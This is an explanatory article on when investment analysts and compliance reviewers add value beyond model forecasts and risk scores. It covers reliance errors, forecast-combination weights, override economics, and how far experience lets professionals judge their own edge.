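# Over-reliance on model outputs in investment analysis and compliance: when professionals can and cannot judge their own added value

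## How models are used in investment analysis and compliance

Firms pay investment analysts and compliance reviewers for their judgment. An investment analyst estimates what a company will earn and what its shares or debt are worth. A compliance reviewer decides whether a customer or payment points to a crime or a breach of the rules. In both jobs, a computer model now often supplies a forecast, risk score or draft report before the person has formed a view. Some of these models are statistical scoring systems of a kind that banks have used for decades. Others are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which produce text on request. The person can make a mistake either by following the output or by departing from it.

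### What analysts and reviewers produce

An equity analyst studies companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. McGraw Hill's *Career Outlook for Equity Analysts* (2025) describes the end product as a judgment on whether a share is undervalued (buy), fairly valued (hold) or overvalued (sell). To reach it, the analyst first forecasts the company's earnings and then sets a price target. Suppose she expects a company to earn $5 a share next year and thinks investors will pay 18 times earnings for that kind of business. Her price target is $90, so if the share trades at $75, she recommends buying it. Analysts can use a model at any of these steps, and an early error affects the later ones. If the earnings forecast is 10% too high, for example, the price target also rises by 10%, to $99.

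Analysts on the "sell side" work for banks and brokers and send their research to outside investors, while "buy-side" analysts advise the fund managers who employ them. Christ, Kim and Yip (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, describe sell-side analysts who build financial models from company reports and from data they gather from customers, suppliers and competitors, and who also arrange meetings between investors and company managers. According to Grennan's *AI and High-Skilled Work*, analysts' value to clients comes from accuracy, access to management and "soft" information, meaning context that is hard to put into figures. Forecasting is therefore only part of the job, and an analyst whose forecasts add no value may still be worth her salary because of the meetings she arranges.

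Credit analysts estimate how likely a company is to default, often express the estimate as a rating, and recommend whether to lend to the company or buy its bonds. A lender earns at most the agreed interest but can lose the whole loan, so credit analysts focus mostly on what could go wrong.

Compliance reviewers who work on financial crime start from an alert, which is a transaction, customer or name match that a monitoring system has flagged. The reviewer compares the flagged activity with what the firm knows about the customer. If there is an innocent explanation, the reviewer records it and closes the alert. Otherwise, the alert goes to a more senior investigator, and if the activity still looks suspicious, the firm reports it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the United States or the National Crime Agency in Britain. Much of this work finds nothing suspicious. In a survey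 of 400 compliance and risk managers in four countries, 56% reported high levels of false positives, up to 80% of alerts (Ripjar, 2026), though Ripjar sells screening software and has reason to emphasize the problem.

### What the model supplies and who decides

Model outputs come in four kinds, and each gives the person a different way to disagree.

| Output | In investment work | In compliance work | What disagreeing involves |
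|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Next year's earnings per share | Probability that a payment is fraudulent | Moving the figure by a chosen amount |
| A ranking | Shares in order of expected return | Alerts in order of risk | Taking up a case from further down the list |
| A recommended action | Buy, hold or sell | Close or escalate | Choosing another action |
| Drafted text | Summary of an earnings call | Narrative for a suspicious activity report | Finding what the draft gets wrong or leaves out |

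A numerical output is the easiest to check later because the size of the person's correction is recorded beside it. Rankings hide disagreement because a reviewer who works through the top fifty alerts never forms a view on the one in place 400. With drafted text, nothing on the page shows what was omitted, so the reviewer can find omissions only by reading the original document, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

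A model's recommended action often depends on whether a score passes a threshold. A bank may set its system to escalate every alert that scores above 0.7, a threshold someone at the bank chose after weighing the harm of a missed crime against the effort of a wasted investigation. A reviewer who objects to an escalation may think the score is too high, or may accept the score and think the threshold is too low. Knowledge of the customer helps the reviewer judge only the score.

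A person can also have one of three roles in the decision. An analyst or reviewer who decides with advice makes the decision and treats the model's output as one input among several. A person who approves the model's decision sees a finished answer and either lets it through or stops it. Under a referral arrangement, the model's output settles most cases without human review, and a person decides only the cases the system refers, usually the doubtful or costly ones. That person sees an unusual mix of cases and may never see the ordinary ones to compare them with.

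Firms mostly say they use models for advice. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey by two British regulators, reports that most AI agents in finance (programs that work through several steps by themselves) recommend actions, while people make the decisions and carry them out. Fewer than 10% of respondents had, or expected to have, agents that approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. But people who formally make the decision can end up simply approving the recommendation, as when a reviewer has four minutes for each alert and the recommended action is already filled in on the screen.

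According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission wants controls proportionate to what an application may do and the harm it could cause, and does not require human sign-off on every output. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that participants at its late 2025 roundtables with regulated firms said AI agents put the idea of a "human in the loop" under strain.

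### Deference and the two mistakes

Deference is the behaviour of adopting a model's output in place of one's own judgment, whether or not that is wise. For example, an analyst who expects earnings of $5 a share defers if she publishes a model's forecast of $4.40 instead. People defer for many reasons, including doubt about their own judgment, and some of these reasons are good. If the model's forecasts for similar companies have usually been more accurate than hers, publishing $4.40 is sensible.

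Over-reliance is the mistake of following the model when one's own judgment, properly used, would have done better. Suppose the analyst based her $5 forecast on a conversation with a supplier about a large new order that was not yet in any database, and the company goes on to earn $4.95. Her forecast was better than the model's, but she gave it up. One result proves little, since a poor forecast can be close by luck, but an analyst who regularly disregards well-founded information like this is over-relying on the model.

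Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of overriding a model when its output was more accurate than the professional's judgment. For example, a credit analyst is impressed by a retailer's managers in a meeting and raises the model's rating of the company. The retailer later defaults, as do many of the other companies whose ratings he has raised after good meetings over the years.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that may or may not lead to a mistake in a given case. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. For example, a reviewer who sees "close" beside an alert might read the file for reasons to close it and pass over the third payment that week to a newly opened account. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when one would accept the same advice from a person. A portfolio manager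 might ignore a model's sell signal because the model was wrong last spring, though he would have listened to a colleague with the same record.

In March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni studied the ban and found, as Christ and colleagues report, that Italian analysts' reports contained less AI-generated text and that earnings forecasts by analysts who had used ChatGPT before became less accurate. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the same research, adds that Italian analysts also issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and that the study compared them with foreign analysts covering the same companies. These findings don't show how much judgment the analysts had been handing over to ChatGPT. But relying on it had, on average, improved their forecasts, so it would be wrong to call that over-reliance just because it was heavy.

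Experimental researchers usually define over-reliance by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people working with AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions work when each case has a right answer, such as whether a name belongs to the person on a sanctions list. They fit forecasts badly because almost every forecast is off by some amount. Suppose a model forecasts earnings of $4.40 per share and the company earns $4.20. An analyst who adopted the model's forecast accepted incorrect advice, but her own forecast would have missed by 80 cents instead of 20. For her, the relevant comparison is between the model's error and the error she would have made alone.

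The experimental literature has moved partly in this direction. The older scoring method, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance whenever the advice was wrong, even if the person had given the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. A newer method from Schemmer and colleagues counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. It measures how often people switched to correct advice when they had been wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they had been right. Simple rates of agreement with the AI cannot separate these two behaviours. Neither can asking people how much they trust the AI, since someone may distrust a system and still have to use it.

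These experiments apply only partly to finance. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices in the field. In 20 of the 22, participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst who opens the model's forecast first has no such answer on record.

### How widely firms use the tools

The most detailed figures on equity analysts come from Christ and colleagues, who surveyed 190 sell-side analysts at 140 investment firms and interviewed more than a dozen. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI at least "a little", but most use was light. The average answer was 1.77 on a scale from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). Fewer than 3% indicated that AI served primarily to develop independent forecasts. Fifty-six analysts named summarising text as an application and 37 named collecting data, while 11 named building a new forecast or estimation model and six named independent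 stock recommendations. The benefit they cited most was lower workload or cost, with 63 mentions against 17 for more accurate estimates. More than half (105) had concerns about accuracy or bias.

These answers are becoming dated, since a working paper on the survey appeared in 2024. They suggest that relying on a tool's summaries was a greater risk for this group than copying its forecasts. Some of the interviewed analysts had caught tools summarising information incorrectly, and an analyst who does all her own forecasting can still build such an error into her forecasts.

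Fund managers report heavier use. In a survey for the Center for Audit Quality, an American body for auditing firms, 68% of institutional investors made extensive or moderate use of AI in investment research and decisions, including 26% who made extensive use, according to Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*. AllMind's *AI in Asset Management* cites two broadly consistent industry surveys. The Alternative Investment Management Association, the hedge funds' trade body, found in 2025 that 95% of 150 managers used generative AI, but the consultancy Mercer found that only 5% of its respondents gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. Investment professionals who spoke to S&P Global likewise said they use AI tools to find and summarise research, and still check the outputs against established sources. They may well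 do so, but someone who had stopped checking without noticing would say the same.

Regulators' surveys cover more of the industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Among the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, but the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Nearly half of the firms using AI in the 2024 survey had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI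 adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. Larger firms adopt sooner, and ten respondents to the regulators' 2026 survey accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's summary.

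The best figure for compliance departments comes from a survey that the research arm of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance commissioned between January and July 2026. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that 86% of the financial institutions surveyed had adopted generative AI for regulatory compliance or planned to, mainly for preventing financial crime, regulatory monitoring and keeping up with new rules. Because the figure includes plans, it doesn't show how many reviewers see a model's recommendation when they open an alert. Ripjar found that 28% of institutions had fully deployed AI in screening and 72% had partly deployed it. No institution was without it, which probably reflects the sample. British firms seem more hesitant. At the Bank of England's roundtables, participants said the risk functions that check a bank's business units were cautious enough to delay new AI systems, and disagreed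 over whether that much caution was right.

All these surveys count tools, so they don't distinguish a firm that uses AI to edit its prose from one that uses it to set the forecast its clients trade on. In a single decision, the analyst's own forecast is $5 and the model's is $4.40. At $4.40 her price target falls to about $79, and with the share at $75 a buy recommendation becomes hard to defend. She could publish her own figure, adopt the model's or settle somewhere between. The right choice depends on her added value, which is how much better decisions are when her judgment is used together with the model's output than when the output is used alone. How can someone who disagrees with a model tell whether their judgment would improve the decision?

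## What it means for human judgment to add value to a model

An analyst who wants to publish a forecast of $5 when the model's is $4.40 could argue that she is more accurate than the model, that she has information the model lacks, or that the firm makes better decisions when she takes part. People often confuse these claims, but only the last is about added value. Being more accurate than the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for adding value.

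### Accuracy, knowledge and better decisions

Emergency doctors are an example of people who are less accurate than a model but still have information it lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared the doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure based on nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. An admission counted as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure or died within 30 days, and a discharge did if the patient neither died nor came back in that time.

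The doctors were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone who scored above 2 would have been right for 66%. Yet the doctors could distinguish between patients with the same nine facts more reliably than chance would explain. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to rank decision-makers. In the same data, the most accurate rule, admitting only patients who scored above 7, was right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care. The doctors sent home about 1% of those patients, so a hospital could reasonably prefer the doctors.

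In compliance, too, a reviewer can be right more often than a model and still make worse decisions, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 20 real cases of money laundering. A model escalates 100 alerts and catches 18 of the 20, so it makes 84 mistakes, of which two are missed cases and 82 are wasted investigations. A reviewer working alone escalates 30 and catches 12, so she makes 26 mistakes, of which eight are missed cases and 18 are wasted investigations. If a missed case does as much harm as 50 wasted investigations, the model's mistakes do as much harm as 182 wasted investigations and the reviewer's do as much as 418. The bank would therefore be worse off if her judgment replaced the model's.

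Knowing something the model does not is closer to added value, but people can use that knowledge badly. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a simple equation that is easy to apply to investment. Suppose a company's earnings depend partly on figures in its accounts and partly on how its suppliers are doing. The model uses only the accounts, but weights them precisely. The analyst reads the accounts and also talks to the suppliers, but takes from each source only whether the news is good or bad. Her forecasts can be much worse than the model's, even after someone corrects them for being too high or too widely spread. But they still contain information about the suppliers that no model trained only on the accounts could provide. Whether the firm gains from that information depends on how much weight it gives her forecasts.

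### How much weight the analyst should get

In 1969, the economists Bates and Granger worked out the best way to combine two forecasts, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*, a review of the research that followed. The method assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero. Here, sₘ is the standard deviation of the model's errors (roughly, the size of a typical miss), sₕ is the standard deviation of the human's errors, and r is the correlation between the two sets of errors. The correlation is close to 1 if the human and the model tend to miss in the same direction on the same cases, and 0 if one's miss doesn't help predict the other's.

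If the human's forecast gets a weight of w and the model's gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is:

w²·sₕ² + (1 − w)²·sₘ² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sₘ·sₕ

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. The lowest point is at:

best w = (sₘ² − r·sₘ·sₕ) / (sₘ² + sₕ² − 2r·sₘ·sₕ)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive whenever they differ. The numerator is positive only when r is less than sₘ/sₕ. A human who is more accurate than the model always meets that condition, because sₘ/sₕ is then above 1, but a less accurate human meets it only if their errors differ enough from the model's.

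Suppose the model's forecasts have a typical error of 10% and the analyst's 15%. The table gives the typical error of the combined forecast at two levels of correlation.

| Weight on the analyst | Error when r = 0.3 | Error when r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (model alone) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 23% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| 100% (analyst alone) | 15.0% | 15.0% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight for the analyst's forecast is about 23%. The firm should move the model's $4.40 forecast by 23% of the 60-cent disagreement, to about $4.54, which makes the price target about $82. Any weight below about 47% improves on the model, so a half-and-half average makes the forecast slightly worse than the model's alone. Whether the analyst's knowledge helps the firm therefore depends on how much weight her forecast gets. The margin is thin, though, and if her typical error were 14%,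 a plain average would beat the model.

At a correlation of 0.8, she should get no weight. Above a correlation of 10/15, or about 0.67, the formula gives her a negative weight, which here is about −24%. Taken literally, this means the firm should move its forecast away from hers. When the model is 10% too high, she is on average 12% too high, so her disagreement mostly exaggerates the model's mistake. Few firms would move away from their analyst's forecast because of an estimated correlation, and research that Wang and colleagues review supports their caution, since ruling out negative weights gave better results than other regression methods.

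According to *Combining Forecasts*, a review of empirical studies, forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. One would expect this of an analyst and a model that both work from the same company filings. Talking to a supplier is valuable partly because it makes the analyst's errors less likely to coincide with the model's.

The firm also has to estimate the weight from past forecasts. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that errors in the estimated weight add to the error of the combination, so a supposedly optimal mix can do worse than a plain average or one of the original forecasts. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, a firm that estimated the weight from eight past forecasts should expect to do slightly worse than the model alone, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. With 30 past forecasts,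 the expected error falls to about 9.5%.

This helps explain why forecasters have found simple averages hard to beat. But a simple average of an analyst's forecast and a model's is safe only when the two are about equally accurate. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* use the example of a company that has one sales forecast from its statistical model and another from its regional managers. They show that if the two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight on each is one half, whatever the correlation between their errors. Adding a much less accurate forecast to an average can make it worse.

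A single weight also treats all her forecasts alike. Her forecast might deserve a weight of 60% when she has just visited the company's main supplier and none when she has only read the annual report. She can adjust the weight this way only if she can tell which kind of case she is in.

### What an override is worth

A compliance reviewer can't close 23% of an alert. For yes-or-no decisions, the calculation instead counts the cases where the person changed the outcome:

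value of overrides = cost of the model errors corrected − cost of the correct outputs spoiled

Suppose a reviewer overrides the model 60 times in a month. She closes 40 alerts that the model marked for escalation, of which 38 were innocent and two were real. She escalates 20 that the model marked for closure, of which one was real and 19 were innocent. She was right 39 times out of 60, or 65% of the time. But if a missed case again costs as much as 50 wasted investigations, her correct overrides saved the equivalent of 88 investigations (38 + 50) and her mistakes cost 119 (100 + 19). The bank would have been better off by 31 investigations if she had never overridden the model. If three of the 20 alerts she escalated had been real instead of one, her success rate would have risen only to 68%, but her overrides would have saved the bank a net 71 investigations.

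The costs also determine how sure she needs to be. At 50 to 1, an alert is worth investigating if it has more than about a 2% chance of being real. A mild suspicion should therefore be enough for her to overrule a recommendation to close, and she should accept that most of those escalations will come to nothing. To overrule a recommendation to escalate, she should be about 98% sure the activity is innocent. A manager who judged her by the share of her overrides that proved correct would encourage the wrong behaviour in both situations.

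Model errors that a professional leaves in place don't change her added value, because the model would have made them without her. They are still losses from over-reliance if she had the knowledge to catch them. If she changes a correct output to a wrong one, that is a loss from under-reliance.

Added value is a lower standard than complementarity, which requires the person and model together to outperform the better of the two alone. If the model's typical error is 10%, the person's is 6% and their joint forecast's is 8%, the person has improved on the model, but the firm would have done better using the person's forecast alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that complementarity is usually a yes-or-no measure, which ignores the size of the gain and the effort it took. The value of overrides does measure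 the size of the gain, but it too leaves out the reviewer's time unless the firm subtracts it. Neither measure can be calculated until the outcomes are known, a limitation that Ferrario and colleagues emphasise, so neither can help a reviewer decide what to do with a current alert.

### The broken leg

Sometimes a person should override a model's output. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgment with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave an example that researchers now call the "broken leg" case. In it, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should disregard that prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare for their effect to be estimated from past cinema visits.

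An investment analyst faces a broken-leg case when a company's only factory burns down overnight and the model's data end with the last quarter. A compliance reviewer faces one when a screening system matches a six-year-old customer's name to that of a general on a sanctions list. The fire and the customer's age are both certain, and each nearly settles the question by itself.

Most facts that feel like broken legs shift the odds only a little, as with the good meeting that led the credit analyst to raise a retailer's rating. The model's inputs may already reflect the same good news, since companies with confident managers often have healthy recent sales.

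Unusual facts are also much more common than they seem. Suppose a customer file contains 20 independent details, each with a 2% chance of looking odd in an ordinary case. About a third of ordinary files will contain at least one oddity. A reviewer who looks for a reason why a case is different will often find one, and the model will not have considered it.

Because real broken legs are rare, even a modest tendency to see false ones can lead to more mistaken overrides than correct ones. Suppose real ones occur in one case out of 100, and an analyst recognises all of them but also sees one in a tenth of the other 99 cases. He overrides the model about 11 times in 100 cases, and about ten of those overrides are mistaken. To break even, the one correct override has to do ten times as much good as an average mistaken one does harm. It may do so if a factory has burned down, but is less likely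 to if the rare fact would have moved the forecast by only a few cents.

People sometimes depart from a model for reasons unrelated to the case. Alur and colleagues cite a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. A judge who did this would presumably have given something in the case file as the reason.

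### Testing for information beyond the model

Researchers can test whether a person's judgments contain information that the model lacks without knowing what that information is. The simplest method is a regression that predicts the actual outcomes from both sets of forecasts:

outcome = a + b₁ × model's forecast + b₂ × human's forecast + error

According to Wang and colleagues, Granger and Ramanathan proposed this regression in 1984 as a way to estimate weights for combining forecasts. The constant, a, absorbs any steady bias, such as an analyst's habitual optimism. Econometricians also use the regression to test whether one forecast makes another redundant, and then call it an encompassing regression. If b₂, the weight on the human's forecasts, is indistinguishable from zero, those forecasts add nothing that a weighted combination could use.

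For unbiased forecasts whose weights sum to one, *Combination of Forecasts* gives a version that is easier to interpret. It predicts the model's miss from the size of the human's disagreement:

outcome − model's forecast = w × (human's forecast − model's forecast) + error

For the analyst with a correlation of 0.3, w would be about 0.23. When her forecast is $1 above the model's, actual earnings tend to be 23 cents above the model's. She disagrees in the right direction, but by about four times too much. Publishing her own figure instead of the model's improves accuracy only when w is above 0.5. A positive result from this test therefore shows that she knows something, and the size of w shows whether she uses it well enough to decide alone.

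Regression works poorly when the two forecasts are nearly identical, because there is little disagreement to learn from. It can also miss knowledge that matters only in certain kinds of cases.

Alur and colleagues designed their audit to avoid assumptions about how the expert thinks. They paired patients who had the same values for all nine of the score's inputs. In each pair, they swapped the two patients' admission decisions with a probability of one half, then counted the errors in the resulting record. They repeated this 1,000 times, starting from the real record each time. If the doctors had been using only the nine inputs plus some random variation, it would not matter which patient in a pair got which decision, and the real record would look much like the shuffled ones.

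In 1,000 identical pairs of patients, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two, an imbalance that would almost never arise by chance. But a swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the score, but it gives little indication of how much that knowledge was worth.

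The audit's conclusion depends on which cases count as identical. If the pairs match on every input available to the model, a positive result means that the expert adds information no model could extract from those inputs. Such matches are hard to find when a model has hundreds of inputs, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit such models. A bank could instead pair alerts that have the same risk score. A positive result would then mean only that the reviewer improves on that score, and a better model might capture the same information from data the bank already holds.

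*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) values the information by comparing the best decisions someone could make with and without it. For a reviewer, the method starts with a record of model outputs, reviewer judgments and outcomes. One statistical model predicts outcomes from the outputs alone, and another uses both the outputs and the reviewer's judgments. For each case, the analysis picks the action with the best expected payoff under each prediction. The average difference in payoff between the two sets of actions is the value of the reviewer's information.

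Suppose 1,000 alerts have low risk scores and 15 of them are real. That 1.5% rate is below the 2% threshold, so without further information the bank should close them all. The reviewer feels uneasy about 100 of them, and six of those turn out to be real. Escalating the 100 wastes 94 investigations but catches six cases that would have cost the equivalent of 300 investigations, so her unease is worth 206 investigations. Now suppose a missed case costs only ten times as much as a wasted investigation. The threshold rises to about 9%, above the 6% rate among the alerts that worried her, so the bank should close even those. Her unease is as informative as before, but it adds no value because it no longer changes any decision.

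This measure is an upper limit because it assumes that someone will use the information perfectly. A real reviewer might escalate twice as many alerts as her unease justifies. Guo and colleagues note that many studies have found people assisted by AI doing worse than the AI alone, which can happen even when the people have useful information.

A test can also miss information if it looks at one piece at a time. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) describes two signals that are each worthless alone but together determine the answer. In compliance, the addresses on an invoice and a shipping document may each mean nothing alone, but a mismatch between them could expose a fake trade. A reviewer who knows only one of the addresses would appear to add nothing until the model had the other.

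*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one alone gives a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83%, but only because the doctor and the system rely on separate evidence. If both had reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of illness.

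### Two hard cases

A reviewer can add value without ever changing a model's output. Suppose she phones customers, asks where their money came from and enters the answers in the file, and the model then produces a new score. The formula for overrides puts her value at zero, even though the final output is right because of her. To measure her added value, the bank has to compare decisions that use the new score with decisions that would have followed from the old one, so "the model alone" has to mean the model without anything she contributed.

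The reviewer's judgment lies in knowing which question to ask. If she worked through a fixed list of questions, the bank would be getting value from the list. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this job by training a language model to read a document alongside another system's recommendation and pick out only the facts that would improve on the recommendation. One test used a heart diagnosis that deliberately ignored two findings in patients' X-ray reports, and the trained model recovered the missing information. Such a tool could eliminate the added value of a reviewer who finds overlooked facts in documents, but not of one who gets facts by phoning the customer, since it can only find what someone has already written down.

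An analyst can have the opposite problem when her insight is good but the model already accounts for it. Say she notices a retailer's unsold stock piling up and concludes that the retailer will have to cut prices. She is right, and most of her competitors have missed it. But the model's forecast of $4.40 already includes a 20-cent reduction for the unsold stock, so her insight adds nothing to the forecast.

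It can even do damage. If she doesn't know what is in the model, she may take off another 20 cents and publish $4.20. Or she may see that the model's forecast is also low and become more confident, as if it were independent evidence. Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In their mathematical model, the benefit of giving someone an AI's advice equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using it badly. When the overlap is large, the penalty can exceed that value, and the person does worse with the advice than without it. Their result concerns what the AI adds for the person, but an analyst who adjusts a model's forecast can count the same evidence twice in the same way.

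She could still help in two situations, even without private information. The model may have the inventory figures but use them poorly, and then her correction improves the forecast until someone retrains the model. Or her estimate and the model's may draw on the same figures but each contain some random error. Averaging the two can then cancel part of that error, provided the correlation between their errors is below sₘ/sₕ.

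An analyst's added value can also change when the model gains new data, even if her own knowledge and skill stay the same. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between a person's knowledge and an AI system's stays roughly stable as the system improves, so long as it draws on the same kinds of data, but can jump when the system gains access to a new kind. An analyst whose edge comes from what suppliers tell her could lose it the week her firm buys a feed of supplier data for the model. Unless someone tells her about the new data, she will go on adjusting the model's forecasts as before.

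## When professionals can judge their own added value

The analyst who hasn't heard about her firm's new supplier data no longer knows where she has an edge over the model. Researchers call the ability to assess one's own capabilities metaknowledge. For someone who works with a model, it means knowing when their judgment is better than the model's. Without it, even a person with valuable private information can't tell which outputs to override.

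### Metaknowledge, skill and confidence

Skill is how often someone is right, and people can have it without metaknowledge, which is knowing when they are right. Suppose a veteran reviewer is right in 85% of cases but has no idea which ones, while the model is right in 90%. She does best to follow the model every time. A trainee who is right far less often can still improve on the model if he overrides it only in the few cases he understands well.

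A reviewer's general confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping her choose which decisions to keep. If she is 80% sure of every decision and right 80% of the time, her confidence matches her accuracy overall, but it is the same for her right decisions as for her wrong ones.

To see the value of metaknowledge, suppose a reviewer and a model both judge whether customers are the people named on a sanctions list. The model is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer in 80%. The reviewer reads Arabic, and in the one case in ten where the name was originally written in Arabic, she is right 95% of the time and the model 70%. In the other cases, she is therefore right about 78% of the time and the model about 92%. A name in Latin letters doesn't always show which language it came from, so she may not recognise every case where she is more accurate than the model.

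| What the reviewer does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgment | 80.0% |
| Uses her own judgment in a random tenth of cases | 89.0% |
| Always follows the model | 90.0% |
| Recognises half the Arabic names and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest | 90.0% |
| Recognises 80% of the Arabic names and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 91.4% |
| Recognises every Arabic name and flags no others | 92.5% |

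Suppose a reviewer is less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on ten of 100 cases. If she recognizes all ten and decides only those herself, she removes a quarter of the model's errors. If she recognizes five and also decides nine of the other 90, she gains nothing, even though her recognition sounds respectable. Each of the five raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.25, and each of the nine lowers it by about 0.14, so the gain and the loss are both 1.25.

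If h is the share of Arabic names she recognises and f is the share of other names she wrongly flags, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

2.5h − 12.5f

She breaks even only if she is five times as likely to flag an Arabic name as a non-Arabic one. The bar is this high because non-Arabic names are nine times as common, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many bad overrides.

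Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, give three conditions under which a person and an AI system can divide cases between them and outperform the better of the two working alone. Each must have knowledge the other lacks, the person or system assigning the cases must recognise this, and the assignments must reflect it. They argue that the most important ability is judging oneself, so people should keep the cases they are certain about and pass on the rest. This works well for tasks where people can be certain, but professionals in finance seldom are. The reviewer might feel competent with 78% accuracy on ordinary names, but she should leave those names to the model because it is right 92% of the time. To decide which cases to keep, she needs to know the model's accuracy as well as her own.

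### What experience can teach

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces real skill only when the environment is regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen and people have enough opportunity to learn those signs. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, because early signs exist and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock picking lacks this regularity. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict how a share would do, the price would already reflect it.

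The opportunity to learn depends on feedback, which should be prompt, clear and complete. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

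An analyst needs more than experience in the job to learn where she beats a model. She has to write down her own forecast before she sees the model's, since otherwise she has nothing to compare with it. The model also has to stay the same long enough for her to learn its weaknesses, because retraining can remove one that she spent two years learning to correct. How well these conditions are met varies widely across the work of analysts and compliance reviewers.

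| Judgment | Regularity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Next quarter's earnings | Fairly high, since orders, prices and costs carry over | A published figure within months, for every company |
| A share's return over five years | Low, since the price already reflects public information | Years late and mixed with luck |
| Whether a name match is the sanctioned person | High when birth dates and documents are available | Often quick, though a match wrongly dismissed may stay hidden |
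| Closing an alert | Moderate, since criminals change their methods | Almost none |
| Filing a suspicious activity report | Moderate | Rare, since firms seldom learn what investigators did with it |

Quarterly earnings come closest to meeting the conditions. The company publishes a number that the analyst can compare with her own forecast and the model's, and she gets one for every company she covers, including those where she followed the model. If she takes a five-year view on a share, she may have changed jobs by the time she learns the outcome, and the firm will probably have replaced the model.

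Reviewers can also learn from sanctions matches when a passport or date of birth settles whether the customer is the person on the list. For a filed report, a reviewer may hear only whether a senior colleague agreed with her. If so, she will learn to predict her colleague's opinion, which may be wrong about the customer.

A person's confidence can therefore be well founded in one part of a job and unfounded in another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. They cite auditors, who may be good at judging "hard" data such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Similarly, an analyst's proven record on quarterly earnings is not evidence that her five-year views are reliable.

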